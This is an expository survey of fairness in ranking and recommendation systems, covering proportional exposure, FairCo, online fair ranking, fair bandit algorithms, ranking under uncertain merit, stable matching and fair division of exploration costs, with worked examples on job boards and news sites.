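Two ranking schemes can have the same table but serve users differently. Take two left-leaning articles, L1 and L2, and two right-leaning ones, R1 and R2. A site could alternate between the lists L1-L2-R1-R2 and R1-R2-L1-L2, or between L1-R2-R1-L2 and R1-L2-L1-R2. Each article appears at any given rank as often under one scheme as under the other, so the tables are identical. But a left-leaning reader who looks only at the top two places finds nothing of interest half the time under the first scheme, and always finds one article under the second. Wang and Joachims (2021), in *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for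 Rankings in Two-Sided Markets*, choose a decomposition of the table that makes each list more varied. They also prove that fairness to users, fairness to items and diversity are separate goals, and that pursuing only one can damage the other two.

The method can in principle handle long catalogues. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) shows how to extend the table so that the same decomposition works when the list has room for only a few of the candidates. The amount of computation is a bigger problem. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021), which uses a similar program when merit is uncertain, notes that solving one makes ranking significantly less efficient.

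Sometimes no fair table exists. With two items, the one at the bottom gets an exposure of 0.63. If the items have relevance 0.8 and 0.5, the weaker item's fair share is 0.627 of the total exposure of 1.63, and it gets slightly more than that even if it is always last. With relevance 0.9 and 0.1, it would get nearly four times its fair share. Exact proportionality is then possible only if the platform sometimes leaves the weaker item out.

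### Adding up attention over many users

A lottery over rankings is fair only in expectation, so an unlucky item can get less than its fair share of attention for a while. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, instead track each item i's total attention, Aᵢ, and total relevance, Rᵢ, across all rankings so far, with both on a common scale. They use a solver to choose each new ranking so that it minimizes Σᵢ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|. An item that missed attention in one search can thus make up for it in a later one, even if the two searches came from different users with different needs.

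With the items of relevance 0.51 and 0.49, this rule alternates which item is on top, starting with the first. Each alternation leaves the first item slightly short of its fair total. After ten rounds the shortfall is large enough that the first item gets two turns on top in a row, and from then on it gets an extra turn about once every eleven rounds. This gives it the same 54% of top positions without a coin toss, and neither item is ever far from its fair total.

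The solver must also keep the quality of each ranking at or above a floor. Putting the second item on top lowers quality for that user by about 1%, so a floor of 99.5% would rule it out every time, even though the fair mixture meets that limit on average. Biega and colleagues mention limiting the average loss as an alternative.

Their method solves an integer program for every search. With n candidates, the program has n² variables, each either 0 or 1, so they first filter the candidates to keep it manageable.

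### Learning merit from clicks

So far we have assumed that the platform knows each item's relevance. The news site described earlier has to learn relevance from clicks, which depend on its own rankings. Suppose the second item is always in second place. Out of 100 users, 49 want it, but only 63% of users look at second place, so about 31 click. Counting clicks would therefore put the item's merit at 0.31 instead of 0.49.

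Morik and colleagues correct for this by dividing each click by the probability that the user saw the item. If cₜ is 1 for a click in round t and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the item's exposure in that round, the estimate after τ rounds is

(1/τ) Σₜ cₜ / pₜ.

A click from second place counts as 1/0.63 = 1.58 clicks, so 31 such clicks per hundred users give an estimated relevance of 0.49. The estimate is right on average for any sequence of rankings the platform has shown, because the chance of a click is relevance times exposure, and dividing by exposure leaves relevance.

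Clicks from places that few people see carry large weights, which makes the estimate noisy. For an item that half of users want, getting a standard error of five percentage points takes roughly 215 users if the item is in second place, but about 3,800 if it is in a place where only one user in twenty looks. If nobody looks at a place, showing an item there provides no information about how many users want it. Morik and colleagues rely on users scrolling down on their own and suggest promoting items at random where users don't, which is a simple version of the deliberate exploration in bandit algorithms.

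The correction also needs accurate exposure figures. If the platform believes that 63% of users look at second place when only 50% do, it will estimate the second item's merit at 0.39 instead of 0.49. Both the fair shares it then aims for and its record of the exposure it has given will be wrong.

For personalised rankings, Morik and colleagues train a neural network to predict what each user will want. Training would normally minimise the squared error (r − R̂)², where r is the user's true interest and R̂ is the prediction. Since r is unknown for items the user didn't see, they expand the square and replace each term containing r with the matching click term divided by exposure. The resulting error has the same expected value as if the platform had known everyone's interests.

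### The FairCo controller

The news site's other fault was that even perfect estimates led to a lopsided front page. On the 1/log₂(1 + rank) curve, ten articles at the top have an average exposure of 0.45 and ten below them 0.25, all because of a readership split of 51 to 49. FairCo, the algorithm by Morik and colleagues, measures such a gap by the *disparity* between two groups, which is

average exposure of group 1 / merit of group 1 − average exposure of group 2 / merit of group 2,

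with exposure averaged over all rounds so far. A positive disparity means that group 2 has had too little. FairCo then sorts the items by

estimated relevance + λ × (number of past rounds) × (disparity against the best-treated group).

Engineers call this a proportional controller because the correction is proportional to the error, as in some thermostats. The constant λ sets how large the correction is for a given error.

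In the two-item example with λ = 0.01, the value that Morik and colleagues use throughout, each round with the first item on top adds 1/0.51 − 0.63/0.49 = 0.67 to the accumulated disparity. After three rounds the disparity is 2.02, so the second item's bonus is 0.0202. This just exceeds the relevance gap of 0.02, so the second item goes on top in round four, which lowers the accumulated disparity by 0.80. The accumulated disparity never rises above about 2.7 after that, and after a thousand users the average disparity is below 0.003.

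Morik and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Once the accumulated disparity between two groups exceeds 1/λ, the bonus is larger than any possible difference in relevance, so the disadvantaged group ranks above the other and the disparity stops growing. Below that level, one more round can add at most a fixed amount. The accumulated disparity is therefore bounded, and the average shrinks like 1/τ however unfair the earlier rankings were.

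The proof assumes that the merit estimates have settled and that ranking one group below another never leaves the lower-ranked group overexposed relative to the higher one, as it would in the example of 0.8 and 0.5. The bound is also loose. With λ = 0.01, it guarantees only that the average disparity is at most about 0.1 after a thousand users in the two-item case. The theorem doesn't limit how much quality users might lose.

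The evidence on quality comes from simulations. In the news experiment, each trial used 30 real articles with published scores for political slant, and simulated readers who were more interested in articles closer to their own views. Sorting by raw clicks gave the worst rankings, and its relevance estimates stayed off by about 0.25 on average. Sorting by corrected clicks gave the best rankings, and the error approached zero, but unfairness fell only slightly. FairCo cut unfairness substantially with a small loss of quality. It also worked when all the early readers were right-leaning, and when the share of left-leaning articles varied from one in thirty to half.

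Over 3,000 users, a version of the linear program that also tracked past disparity did no better than FairCo and took far longer to compute. That is good news for platforms, since they can already sort by an adjusted score, as FairCo does.

In the film experiment, five studios shared the exposure. Morik and colleagues took 100 films that divided opinion and the 10,000 users who had rated most of them, filled in the missing ratings with a statistical model and simulated the clicks. FairCo again reduced unfairness with a small loss of ranking quality. It could equalise either exposure or clicks, each measured per unit of merit, but equalising clicks sometimes made exposure less fair.

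FairCo did less well in a later comparison. *Beyond Exposure* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two standard collections of search results, showing five documents at a time. In the smaller collection, with about 19 candidates per query and known relevance, FairCo cut exposure unfairness by 89% and reached 83% of the best possible quality. The larger collection had about 120 candidates per query, and the system had to learn their relevance. There FairCo reached 38% of the best possible quality, the same as a random order, while sorting by estimated relevance reached 51%. These figures are for each method's fairest setting, and a platform could choose a milder one. Still, they show that the 0.4% loss in the two-item example depends on the items being nearly equal.

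### Other objectives, one user at a time

FairCo's weight on fairness grows with every round until the disparity disappears. A platform may prefer to stop at a compromise or to pursue another aim, such as helping the worst-off sellers. *Fast Online Ranking with Fairness of Exposure* (Usunier, Do and Dohmatob, 2022) gives an algorithm for any such objective that is smooth and concave. Roughly, a smooth objective has no sudden bends, and under a concave one, a mix of two outcomes scores at least as high as the average of their scores.

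These objectives are hard to optimise online because one user's best ranking depends on what everybody else has seen. The algorithm, OFFR, uses a technique that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. When a user arrives, OFFR calculates, for each item, how much the objective would rise if that item got slightly more exposure to that user. It sorts the items by this increase, shows the top of the list and updates its running averages. Each user sees one definite ranking, and the averages move towards those of the best mixture of rankings.

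One objective in the paper adds up a concave function of every user's utility and every item's exposure. With logarithms, the score of item j for user i is

μᵢⱼ / (η + uᵢ) + (β/m) / (η + vⱼ),

where μᵢⱼ is the item's value to the user, uᵢ the user's average utility so far, vⱼ the item's average exposure and m the number of items. The constant β sets the weight on items. Items with little exposure get a larger bonus, and for users who have been poorly served, relevance counts for more.

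The constant η prevents division by zero, but it also weakens the priority for the worst-off. If η is close to zero, an item with an exposure of 0.05 gets about ten times the bonus of one with 0.5. If η is 1, the value in the main experiments, the first item gets only about 1.4 times as much, and no item can get more than twice the bonus of another. Someone who picks this objective to help neglected sellers should check η as well as β.

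Usunier and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall from the best achievable value. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t requests, so a hundred times as many requests cut it to a tenth. They tested OFFR on listening data from the music service Last.fm, with 15,000 users, 15,000 artists and lists of 40. Given the same amount of computing, OFFR came closer to the optimum than an existing method that ranks for all users at once for roughly the first 15 million requests. The existing method did better after that, which agrees with the theory.

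OFFR and FairCo also behave differently early on. With a large fairness weight β, OFFR reached its fairness target quickly but took much longer to recover quality for users. FairCo with a small λ started with high quality and became fairer over time. Usunier and colleagues could imitate FairCo's pattern by raising β gradually. Their experiments assumed the platform already knew every user's preferences, so unlike FairCo's, they didn't test learning those preferences while ranking.

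OFFR can also balance each item's audience across groups of users. Job advertisements may reach mostly men or mostly women even if every employer gets a fair amount of exposure overall. Usunier and colleagues added a penalty for unequal exposure across groups, and on the Last.fm data the algorithm came close to perfect balance with very little loss of quality. The platform needs to know each user's group to do this, and it may lack that information or be barred from using it.

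Max-min and leximin are the extreme case of alpha-fairness, which OFFR can optimise in a slightly modified form. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) studies another family of objectives, the *generalised Gini* functions. Each is a weighted sum of the participants' utilities, sorted from lowest to highest, with weights that never increase along the list. Equal weights give the ordinary total, and putting all the weight on the lowest utility gives max-min. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, the result is in practice leximin.

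With weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, the job board's sorted exposures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 score 0.42, its proportional exposures score 0.52, and equal exposure scores 0.53. The formula has a sharp bend wherever two participants tie, because they swap weights there, and fair rankings tend to produce such ties. Because of these bends, OFFR's guarantee doesn't apply until the formula is smoothed.

### When exposure does not turn evenly into income

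The same exposure can be worth more to a seller at one time than at another. Suppose two equally good restaurants take turns at the top of a list. One is on top at lunchtime, when each look brings in 3 dollars, and the other is on top in the afternoon, when each look brings in 1 dollar. If one person opens the app in each period, both restaurants get an exposure of 1.63, but the one on top at lunchtime earns 3.63 dollars and the other earns 2.89.

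Li and colleagues therefore propose that cumulative income should be proportional to relevance. They model income as exposure multiplied by a rate that varies with the item and the time. Their algorithm fills the list from the top, scoring each candidate by its relevance plus a correction for the income it is owed. The correction accounts for the income the new placement will bring and for the items already placed above it, so an item slightly behind on income doesn't end up far ahead when exposure is worth a lot.

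Li and colleagues compared the new algorithm with several existing methods, which they adapted to count income. In the smaller collection, with advertising data and known relevance, the new algorithm had an income unfairness of 1.21, compared with 2.22 for the adapted FairCo and 24.18 for sorting by relevance. It kept 88% of the best possible quality, slightly more than FairCo's 86%. The income rates came from real advertising and shopping records, but Li and colleagues assigned them to documents arbitrarily. They also gave every algorithm the current rate, which a real platform would have to predict.

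This standard can also reward a shop for a fault that the measure of relevance missed. If a shop earns half as much per view because its prices put people off, equal income requires showing it twice as often. The case for correcting income differences is stronger when they come from timing or location that the platform controls. More exposure also doesn't help a candidate who already has as many matches as they can accept.

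### Exposure targets when the advice is unreliable

A platform's own predictions may also be unreliable. *Learning-Augmented Online Allocation Under Unreliable Advice* (Pokou, 2026) studies a system that picks one item per request and aims to give each group a fixed share of exposure. The system combines a learned prediction with a cautious fallback score based on popularity, then subtracts a penalty for groups that have had more than their share so far. The penalty grows with the accumulated excess, much like FairCo's bonus. The target shares are set in advance, so a biased prediction can't change them.

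Pokou bounds the loss in reward per request by twice the weighted average of the two scores' errors. If the prediction is off by 0.1 on average and the fallback by 0.2, and each has half the weight, the loss is at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound guarantees little unless at least one of the scores is accurate, and the platform has to choose the weights without knowing which one is.

In simulations where the prediction systematically favoured some groups, following it alone left one group's exposure 59 percentage points from its target. The full method reduced this gap to 34 points, which is still very unequal, and kept the reward about the same. Recommending by popularity alone came within 4 points of the target, but with about 6% less reward. When the bias came with heavy random noise, the full method cut the gap from 15 points to 1.5. Pokou proves that the gap stays small if the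 penalty is strong enough and a suitable item from an underexposed group is always available, so the remaining 34-point gap suggests that at least one of these conditions failed. It is unclear how realistic the test was, since the paper describes the data as film ratings in one place and as synthetic in another.

### Is proportional exposure the right standard?

Making exposure proportional to merit sounds natural, but it is only one possible rule. Biega and colleagues openly call it a normative claim, borrowed from the idea in psychology and economics that rewards should match contributions. The job board shows how it compares with other rules:

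| Rule | Exposure of bakery, warehouse, clinic | Applications per 100 visitors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by merit | 0.90, 0.50, 0.20 | 37.8, 20.0, 7.6 | 65.4 |
| Exposure proportional to merit | 0.56, 0.53, 0.51 | 23.5, 21.3, 19.3 | 64.1 |
| Equal exposure | 0.53, 0.53, 0.53 | 22.4, 21.3, 20.3 | 64.0 |
| Largest minimum of applications | 0.51, 0.53, 0.56 | 21.3, 21.3, 21.3 | 63.9 |

The max-min rule gives the most exposure to the least popular employer, which the proportional rule would never do. But when merits are close, as they are here, replacing sorting matters much more than which rule replaces it. The last three rows differ by 0.2 applications in total, and each gives the clinic more than twice as many applications as sorting does.

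The choice of rule matters much more when merits are far apart. Suppose a search finds five excellent documents with a merit of 1 and a hundred poor ones with a merit of 0.1. Proportional exposure gives two-thirds of users' attention to the poor ones. In the benchmarks Li and colleagues used, even documents that judges called irrelevant have a relevance of 0.1, which probably explains part of FairCo's poor results there. Proportional exposure also rewards anyone who lists the same product twice, since each copy gets its own share.

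Proportionality also depends on the scale used to measure merit. If one hotel has four stars and another has two, the first deserves twice the exposure. If the same ratings run from zero to four instead of one to five, the hotels have three stars and one, and the first deserves three times as much. Using the probability that someone wants an item as its merit avoids this problem because zero has a definite meaning, but ratings must first be converted into probabilities. The conversion in FairCo's film experiment is so steep that 3.2 stars becomes an 88% chance of liking the film and 2.8 stars becomes 12%.

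Even people who accept the rule can disagree about how far a ranking is from satisfying it. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) lists several formulas for measuring this. One compares ratios of exposure to merit, and another multiplies each item's exposure by the other's merit to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose one pair of items has merits of 0.5 and 0.01 and exposures of 0.5 and 0.03, while a second pair has equal merits of 0.5 and exposures of 0.9 and 0.5. The ratio formula rates the first pair as about six times more unfair than the second, while the product formula rates the second as 400 times more unfair than the first. The product formula seems safer for large catalogues because the ratio formula puts great weight on items that hardly anyone wants. The paper's training method works with any differentiable formula of this kind,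 so a platform can easily try more than one.

Dividing exposure in proportion to merit is simple, but a better argument for it is that it follows from a specific view of what exposure is worth. Suppose a platform values each percentage increase in an item's exposure in proportion to the item's merit. The best division of a fixed amount of exposure is then proportional to merit, which is a weighted version of proportional fairness. If the platform instead values percentage increases equally for all items, the best division is equal exposure. Someone who rejects the first way of valuing exposure has no reason to accept the proportional rule.

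All these defences assume that the merit scores measure merit fairly. Singh and Joachims note that the men's small advantage in their example might come from 3% of employers being prejudiced, but they set that problem aside. Correcting clicks for position doesn't remove this bias, because prejudiced employers don't click on a woman's profile even when they see it. Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention when a platform suspects bias that it cannot confidently correct. For the six applicants, this would change the women's average exposure by only 2%, but their exposure would no longer depend on the prejudiced employers' opinions.

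## Treating participants fairly before their merit is known

Correcting clicks for position works only if users have some chance of seeing every item. Suppose the job board can feature only one employer per visitor. If a visitor is shown the bakery, their clicks give the board no information about the clinic. The board has to decide how often to feature employers it has little data on, and how far it may judge them on that data.

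### Learning by showing

This is a bandit problem. The platform chooses among K options in each of T rounds, and option a has an unknown average reward μₐ. On the job board, the reward is 1 if the visitor wants the job and 0 if not.

Many bandit algorithms build on one of two ideas. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithms put an interval around each estimate and pick the option whose interval has the highest upper end. If 42 of 100 visitors wanted the bakery job and 4 of 10 wanted the clinic job, the upper ends of ordinary 95% intervals are 52% and 70%, so the board features the clinic job. Either the clinic job turns out to be popular or its interval soon shrinks. *Thompson sampling*, which dates from a 1933 paper on medical trials, starts with a probability distribution over each option's average reward and updates it as results come in, giving a *posterior* distribution. In each round,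 the algorithm draws one value per option from the posteriors and picks the option with the highest draw.

Both methods eventually show the best option to nearly everyone, because every worse choice adds to the regret. With true rates of 42%, 40% and 38%, the warehouse and the clinic end up with almost no visitors. A platform might object that it is wrong to favour one employer while the evidence is still weak, or that a two-point lead never justifies giving one employer all the visitors. The fairness rules below differ mainly in which objection they address.

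### Never favouring a worse option

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues address the first objection in *Fairness in Learning* (2016). Under their rule, an algorithm may pick one option with a higher probability than another only if the first option's true average reward is higher. The algorithm must obey this rule in every round and for every pair of options, with at most a small probability δ of ever breaking it.

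The rule can worsen a platform's results while the platform is still learning, because it must give two options equal chances until it has enough data to tell which is better. If the platform already knew all the averages, it could satisfy the rule by always picking the best option.

Their algorithm, FairBandits, keeps a confidence interval for each option. Two options are *linked* if their intervals overlap, and *chained* if a series of links connects them. In each round, the algorithm finds the option with the highest upper bound, picks at random from that option and all those chained to it, and permanently drops the rest.

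Everyone in the chain must be treated equally, even those whose intervals don't overlap. Suppose the intervals are 40.5–43.5% for the bakery, 38.5–41.5% for the warehouse and 36.5–39.5% for the clinic. The board can be confident that the bakery is more popular than the clinic. But it can't yet favour the bakery over the warehouse or the warehouse over the clinic, so all three must have the same chance.

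This can last a long time. If FairBandits runs with a δ of 5% and its estimates match the true rates, its intervals for the bakery and the clinic stop overlapping after about 34,000 showings each. The warehouse's interval still links them until about 150,000 showings each, after which the bakery gets every visitor.

Joseph and colleagues prove that the regret of FairBandits over T rounds with k options grows no faster than √(k³T), ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee is meaningful only when T is well above k³. Without the fairness rule, standard algorithms have a meaningful guarantee after a number of rounds proportional to k. With a hundred options, ignoring constant factors, the guarantee becomes meaningful after about a million rounds with the fairness rule and about a hundred without it.

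No fair algorithm can avoid this delay. The proof uses k options whose average rewards lie between 1/3 and 2/3, on levels spaced 1/(3k) apart. Each option is equally likely to be on either of two adjacent levels, so any two neighbours have a 1/4 chance of being exactly equal. A fair algorithm has to treat neighbours alike until it is nearly certain that they differ, and detecting such a small gap takes on the order of k² observations of an option. Until then, treating each pair of neighbours alike means treating all k options alike, so collecting the observations takes on the order of k³ rounds. During that time the average reward is about 1/2, although the best option would give at least 2/3. The same bound holds even if fairness only requires equal chances for exactly equal options.

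Fair learning can take much longer when the platform chooses between individuals with different features. Joseph and colleagues consider a lender who compares one applicant from each of several groups, where the same exam score or credit history may predict something different in each group. Fair learning is then about as hard as "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner may answer "I don't know" but must be right whenever it makes a prediction. If repayment depends linearly on the features, the learning time grows only polynomially with the number of features. It grows exponentially if people repay only when they meet all of an unknown set of conditions, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) still uses chained intervals, but it removes the need to sort applicants into groups and lets the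 platform choose several people in each round.

The rule protects participants from premature judgments only while their merit is uncertain. Once the bakery's two-point lead is certain, the rule allows the board to give the bakery everything.

### Chances in proportion to merit

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, answer the second objection by bringing merit-based exposure into the bandit problem. An option's exposure here is its probability of selection. The platform chooses a merit function f that turns an average reward into a positive number, and the fair probability of showing option a is

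π\*(a) = f(μₐ) / Σ_b f(μ_b).

If merit is the rate at which visitors want the job, the fair shares on the job board are 35%, 33.3% and 31.7%. With a steeper merit function, f(μ) = exp(10μ), they are 40%, 33% and 27%. As f gets steeper, the rule approaches the ordinary one, which gives everything to the best option.

Because the goal has changed, Wang and colleagues measure regret against the fair rule instead of the best option. If πₜ(a) is the probability of showing option a in round t, then

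- reward regret = Σₜ Σₐ (π\*(a) − πₜ(a)) μₐ
- fairness regret = Σₜ Σₐ |π\*(a) − πₜ(a)|.

If the board always features the bakery and merit is the plain rate, the fairness regret is 0.65 + 0.333 + 0.317 = 1.3 per visitor, out of a maximum of 2. The reward regret is negative, about −0.02 per visitor, because this unfair policy wins slightly more applications than the fair one. A good score on reward regret therefore means little without checking the fairness regret too.

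Both of their main algorithms act as if a plausible guess at the averages were true. FairX-UCB makes an optimistic guess. In each round it

1. puts an interval around each option's average reward, with a width proportional to 1/√n after n showings
2. searches within the intervals for the set of averages under which the fair rule would earn the most
3. calculates the fair probabilities for those averages
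4. draws an option with those probabilities and records the reward.

The second step is hard to compute because raising one option's average also takes exposure from the others. FairX-TS replaces the search with a random draw from the posterior of each option's average, then calculates fair probabilities from the draws. This gives every option a share of the exposure, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling would pick the option with the highest draw.

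For both algorithms, reward regret grows at most like √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound per visitor shrinks like 1/√T, as it does for OFFR. For FairX-TS, the reward bound is an average over markets drawn from an assumed prior. The bound on fairness regret is larger by a factor of L/γ, where γ is the smallest merit an option can have and L is the steepest slope of f.

Wang and colleagues also prove that both γ and L need limits. If the smallest merit may be as low as 1/√T, or the slope as steep as √T, then for some merit functions, every algorithm has an expected fairness regret of at least 0.015T in some market, which is at least 0.015 per visitor however large T is.

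For example, suppose a platform splits 10,000 visitors evenly between two options that each succeed about half the time. The measured gap in success rates has a standard error of about one percentage point. If merit counts only the part of a rate above 50%, an option with a 52% rate has twice the merit of one with a 51% rate and deserves two-thirds of the exposure, but the platform can't reliably tell from the data which option has the higher rate. With f(μ) = exp(100μ), merit is never close to zero, but a one-point gap multiplies it by 2.7, which causes the same problem. A platform that wants proportional shares should choose a merit function that doesn't assign very different merit to options whose success rates are too close to distinguish.

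In 2017, Liu and colleagues proposed a related standard called calibrated fairness. It requires an algorithm to select each option with the probability that its reward would be the largest, and to give options of similar merit similar chances in every round. According to Wang and colleagues, Liu's algorithm works only for yes-or-no rewards, and its regret bound grows like (KT)^(2/3). After a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while the √T in the FairX bounds is 1,000. The FairX bounds are lower partly because those algorithms have to be fair only in total over the rounds, rather than in each one.

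In one test on recorded data, Wang and colleagues turned a set of yeast genes with 14 possible labels into a bandit problem, where each label was an option and earned a reward if a randomly drawn gene carried it. After two million rounds, ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling gave virtually all exposure to one label, although another was only slightly less common. The FairX algorithms came close to the fair shares. A simpler method, which mostly relied on current estimates and occasionally explored at random, also did surprisingly well. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because a fair rule keeps showing every option, which produces exploration as a side effect.

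The experiments also used click records from a Yahoo news page that had picked its articles at random. Because the picks were random, a new algorithm can be tested without bias and without live users by keeping only the visits on which it would have picked the same article. On this data, the FairX algorithms were still far fairer than the ordinary ones. But when the algorithms predicted rewards from features, fairness regret no longer levelled off, probably because the linear model didn't match the data.

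### Chances that follow the evidence

Suppose the board has featured the bakery and the warehouse to about 80 visitors each, and the estimated rates are 42% and 40%. With so few observations, the bakery has only about a 60% chance of being the more popular employer. Sorting by the estimates puts the bakery first for every visitor, despite the roughly 40% chance that the warehouse is more popular.

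*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* argues that unfairness mainly arises this way. Merit can't be observed directly, so ratings, grades and clicks are only evidence for estimating a posterior distribution over merits. A ranking is fair if, for every k, each participant's chance of being in the top k places is at least their probability of deserving to be there. In this example, the warehouse should come first for 40% of visitors.

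The platform can also weaken the requirement by choosing a strength φ between 0 and 1. Each participant's chance of a top-k place must then be at least φ times the probability that they deserve it. At φ = 1/2, the warehouse must come first at least 20% of the time and the bakery at least 30%. A platform that wants the most applications also puts the bakery first in the remaining 50%, so the bakery comes first 80% of the time.

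Thompson sampling gives full fairness. The platform draws one merit for each participant from the posterior and sorts by the draws, so each participant's chance of getting a place equals the posterior probability that they deserve it. For fairness of strength φ, the platform can use this ranking with probability φ and the best-guess ranking otherwise. In the example, half the visitors see the bakery first and the other half get a 60/40 lottery, so the warehouse comes first 20% of the time overall.

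Mixing is simple but can lose more expected merit than fairness requires. Suppose an employer has two equally good interview slots and three applicants. Ana is known to be good, with a merit of 1, while Ben and Cara each have an even chance of a merit of 1 or 0. If all three are good, which happens a quarter of the time, a random tie-break leaves Ana out one time in three. She therefore deserves a slot with probability 11/12, and Ben and Cara with probability 13/24 each. Always interviewing Ana and tossing a coin for the other slot gives Ben and Cara 12/24 each. This meets the fairness requirement at any strength up to 12/13 and loses no expected merit. Mixing at strength 12/13 loses about 2.6% of the expected merit, because the sampled rankings sometimes leave Ana out. A linear program like the one for fair exposure finds the better solution.

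The three rules and ordinary sorting can give quite different results in the same case. The table shows the share of first places, or of featured slots, for the bakery and the warehouse:

| Rule | After about 80 showings each | Once the board is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by estimate | 100 : 0 | 100 : 0 |
| Never favour a worse option | 50 : 50 | 100 : 0 |
| Proportional to merit | about 51 : 49 | 51 : 49 |
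| Follow the posterior | 60 : 40 | 100 : 0 |

The rules also conflict. Equal chances give the bakery less than the 60% it deserves on the evidence, but a 60/40 split breaks the rule of Joseph and colleagues if the warehouse is actually more popular. Someone who thinks the winner shouldn't take everything needs the proportional rule, since under the other two the winner still takes everything eventually.

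Following the posterior ignores how much better one participant is than another. Suppose a research funder compares a proposal of certain merit 1 with one that has a 1% chance of a merit of 1,000 and is otherwise worthless. The risky proposal has ten times the expected merit, but the rule allows it to win only 1% of the time. The paper argues that a funder who wants breakthroughs should define merit as the probability of producing one. This makes the rule workable, but the results then depend largely on how merit is defined.

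Limited evidence suggests that fairness lowers ranking quality only slightly. Simulations on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, ranked 40 films of one genre using a 10% sample of the ratings. Full fairness lowered ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under the most extreme settings.

An experiment also tested Thompson sampling with real users at an online data-mining conference in 2020, where participants received personal recommendations of papers to read. A random half got lists sorted by estimated relevance, and the rest got lists from Thompson sampling. Sampling roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest band of exposure. Users looked through about 10.8 pages of results under either system.

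Users of the sampled lists opened fewer abstracts on average than other users (2.7 against 3.7) but bookmarked more papers. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with only 461 active users, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real loss. The researchers chose the amount of uncertainty about each paper by a rule of thumb, so the experiment tested how users respond to sampled lists, but not whether the lists were sampled with the right probabilities.

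### Matching people to jobs

In ranking, we assume that everyone wants the top place, but job applicants want different jobs. Suppose Ana and Ben are about equally qualified, and Ana would rather work at the bakery while Ben would rather work at the clinic. To treat similar people alike, we might toss a coin for the bakery job, but then both would sometimes get the job they like less. *Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty* (Devic, Kempe and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by treating merit as an entitlement to something a person wants.

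If merits were known, a matching would be fair when nobody loses a job to someone less qualified if they prefer that job to their own. Such a matching is called a *stable matching*, and the Gale–Shapley algorithm finds one. Each applicant applies to their favourite job, each job provisionally keeps its best applicant so far, and those it turns down apply to their next choice. This repeats until no job turns anyone down. Because the applicants do the applying, each gets the best job they could have in any stable matching.

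When merits are uncertain, Devic and colleagues imagine drawing them from the posterior many times and running Gale–Shapley on each draw. For every k, a fair lottery must give each applicant one of their top k choices at least as often as these runs do. If Ana and Ben both want the bakery and Ana is 60% likely to be the better baker, she should get it 60% of the time. If only Ana wants it, she always gets it, even if Ben might be the better baker.

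Drawing merits once and running Gale–Shapley once on them meets the fairness standard, but a linear program can do better for the platform. Full fairness fixes every probability in ranking, but several lotteries may be fully fair in matching, so the platform can choose the one it values most. On data for 200 users of a dating site, the linear program beat mixing at every positive strength of the fairness requirement, including full fairness.

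The program requires the probability that each applicant deserves each choice, which in practice the platform estimates from a limited number of draws. If an applicant deserves a job one time in a thousand, a hundred draws will probably miss it, and the program may then give that person no chance. Devic and colleagues therefore add a small amount to everyone's estimated chances and prove that the loss in fairness and value is small with enough draws. They also report a serious mistake in the proof of the corresponding result in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, and their own proof covers that case.

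The guarantee protects only the applicants. *Improving Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty* aims to extend it to employers.

It is also possible to disagree about what uncertain priority entitles people to. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in the Assignment Problem with Uncertain Priorities*, study university places for which all applicants have one common order of priority, known only as a probability distribution. They define two standards based on envy:

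- If Ana is at least as likely as Ben to be in the top k for every k, she should prefer her own lottery over places to his.
- If Ana outranks Ben with probability p, she should prefer the place she actually gets to his at least that often.

Each standard permits some unfair lotteries. If Ana certainly has more merit than Ben, the comparison of lotteries allows giving them equal chances of the better place. Suppose instead that they have equal merit and there are a hundred places. A lottery could give Ana the best place and Ben the worst half the time, and Ana the worst and Ben the second worst the other half. Only Ana has a chance at a good place, but the comparison of outcomes allows this lottery because each places above the other half the time.

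Shen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always satisfy both. Drawing an order of priority and letting people choose in turn satisfies the comparison of outcomes, but it can leave people with lotteries that they would all swap for others. Two new algorithms avoid this problem and satisfy the comparison of lotteries instead.

### Who pays for exploration

Exploration also burdens the people who try the options. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) ask how to divide this burden between groups, such as patients of different races or ages. They prove that policies with the lowest total regret divide it least fairly, because these policies explore on the most disadvantaged groups whenever possible.

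This happens in a hypothetical drug trial where doctors need to test a new drug on 100 patients. The drug's true cure rate is 40%, while the existing treatment cures 60% of patients in group 1 and 50% in group 2. Each test therefore loses an expected 0.2 cures in group 1 but only 0.1 in group 2. Total regret is lowest if the doctors run all 100 tests on group 2, so that group bears the entire expected loss of 10 cures because its existing treatment is worse.

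Baek and Farias use the *Nash bargaining solution*, which picks the arrangement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. Suppose that without shared results each group would need its own 100 tests, and group 1 would lose 20 cures and group 2 would lose 10. Testing only on group 2 saves group 1 all 20 cures but saves group 2 none, so the product is zero. The product is largest with 50 tests in each group, when group 1 loses 10 cures instead of 20 and group 2 loses 5 instead of 10.

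The total loss is 15 cures instead of 10, which is the price of fairness here. Baek and Farias derive optimally fair policies with a small price of fairness, and illustrate them with a case study of dosing the blood thinner warfarin. Some matching algorithms instead limit the largest regret of any participant. The same argument applies to a job board that tries out unproven listings. Showing them mainly to visitors with few good alternatives keeps total regret low, but gives those visitors the most bad recommendations.

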